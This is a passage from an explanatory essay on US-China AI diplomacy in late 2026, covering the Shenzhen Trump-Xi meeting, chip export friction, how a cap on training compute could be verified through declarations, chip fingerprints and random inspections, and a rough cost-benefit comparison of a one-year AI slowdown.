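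It is unclear whether that session took place, as neither government appears to have confirmed it by early December. On November 10 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call to guard against AI's safety risks together but mentions no session of the dialogue. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a Caixin opinion piece of November 24, Gilad Abiri still described the session as due that month.

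The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The reported agreement is broader than Xi and President Biden's November 2024 statement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but compliance is almost impossible to check. An officer with two seconds to approve a machine's choice of target would count as involved, and an army could remove even that step by changing its software.

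Chip controls remain the main source of friction. Trump and Xi were warm toward each other in Shenzhen, but new tension over American limits on advanced AI chips arose just before they met, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global rules for AI on the day of the meeting. The two were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

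Many Americans doubt that China would keep an agreement to slow down. The Soviet germ programme is a good reason to doubt any agreement without inspections, but Chinese officials have no better reason to trust an American promise. Neither country would need to trust the other much if both could check compliance. A limit that China could evade undetected would be worth little even if its current leaders were sincere.

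The terms would matter too. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit of three battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. It came to resent this as a mark of inferiority and announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. China could likewise come to resent and leave an agreement that froze AI development while the United States was ahead. It might more readily accept a ceiling that both countries could reach than a slower pace that kept it permanently in second place.

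### How to check a limit on computing power

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to limit, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly

number of chips × useful operations per second × seconds.

Suppose two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which California's SB 53 applies. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. A developer would reach the limit in 29 days with 100,000 of these chips, 289 days with 10,000, and nearly eight years with 1,000. At first, inspectors could therefore ignore small collections of chips.

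Each country would first declare its large data centres and chips. The other would check this declaration against sales records, satellite photographs and electricity use, which would make a large undeclared site difficult to hide.

Checking what the declared chips are doing is harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip store, at intervals, a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The fingerprint would not reveal the model, but the developer could not later pretend that it came from a different one. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to produce training records that matched the chips' fingerprints. Repeating a small part of the training would show whether the records were genuine.

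If a site has 100,000 chips and a forbidden run uses 1% of them, an inspector who examines 300 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one from that run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Random checks could therefore reveal cheating while showing inspectors very little else, much as the X-ray machines did at Votkinsk.

The method still has several unsolved problems. It depends on chips that neither government can tamper with, and neither is likely to trust the other's chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip contained a hidden way to track or disable it, which Nvidia denied. To repeat part of a training run, inspectors would also need access to the model itself, perhaps in a secure building that both sides guard, but the two governments have no such building. Random checks also cannot find chips that are missing from the list, and smugglers have already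 moved large numbers of chips.

Better training methods would also make the limit less effective. If each year they halved the computing power needed for a given ability, after three years a developer with 1,000 chips could do in one year what would have taken eight years at the start. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller sites.

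The most awkward problem is deciding what to count. Models now learn partly by producing enormous numbers of answers and getting feedback on them, which looks much like serving customers. Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI improving itself would be even harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to tell whether thousands of copies of a model were writing software for a bank or designing their own successor. That would be very hard to do without reading the work. A crude cap on the total computing power at each site would be easier to verify, but it would also restrict hospitals, shops and scientists who share the same chips.

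### What a slowdown would cost

Slowing AI would also delay the good it could do. Amodei, whose father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, thinks that good could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years.

We can at least compare the lives a slowdown might lose with those it might save. Suppose a one-year slowdown postponed medical advances that would have saved eight million lives that year. About eight billion people are alive, so on this measure alone the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is several per cent, and that a year of safety work would remove a good part of it, should therefore accept the delay, but someone who thinks the chance is one in a million should not.

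The real loss would probably be smaller than in this example. Under a limit on new frontier models, doctors and researchers could still use existing ones, and a new drug spends years in clinical trials however quickly someone discovers it. But the gain might be smaller too, because a year's delay achieves little if companies use it to prepare to go faster afterwards. Embedded evaluators could report how companies used the year.
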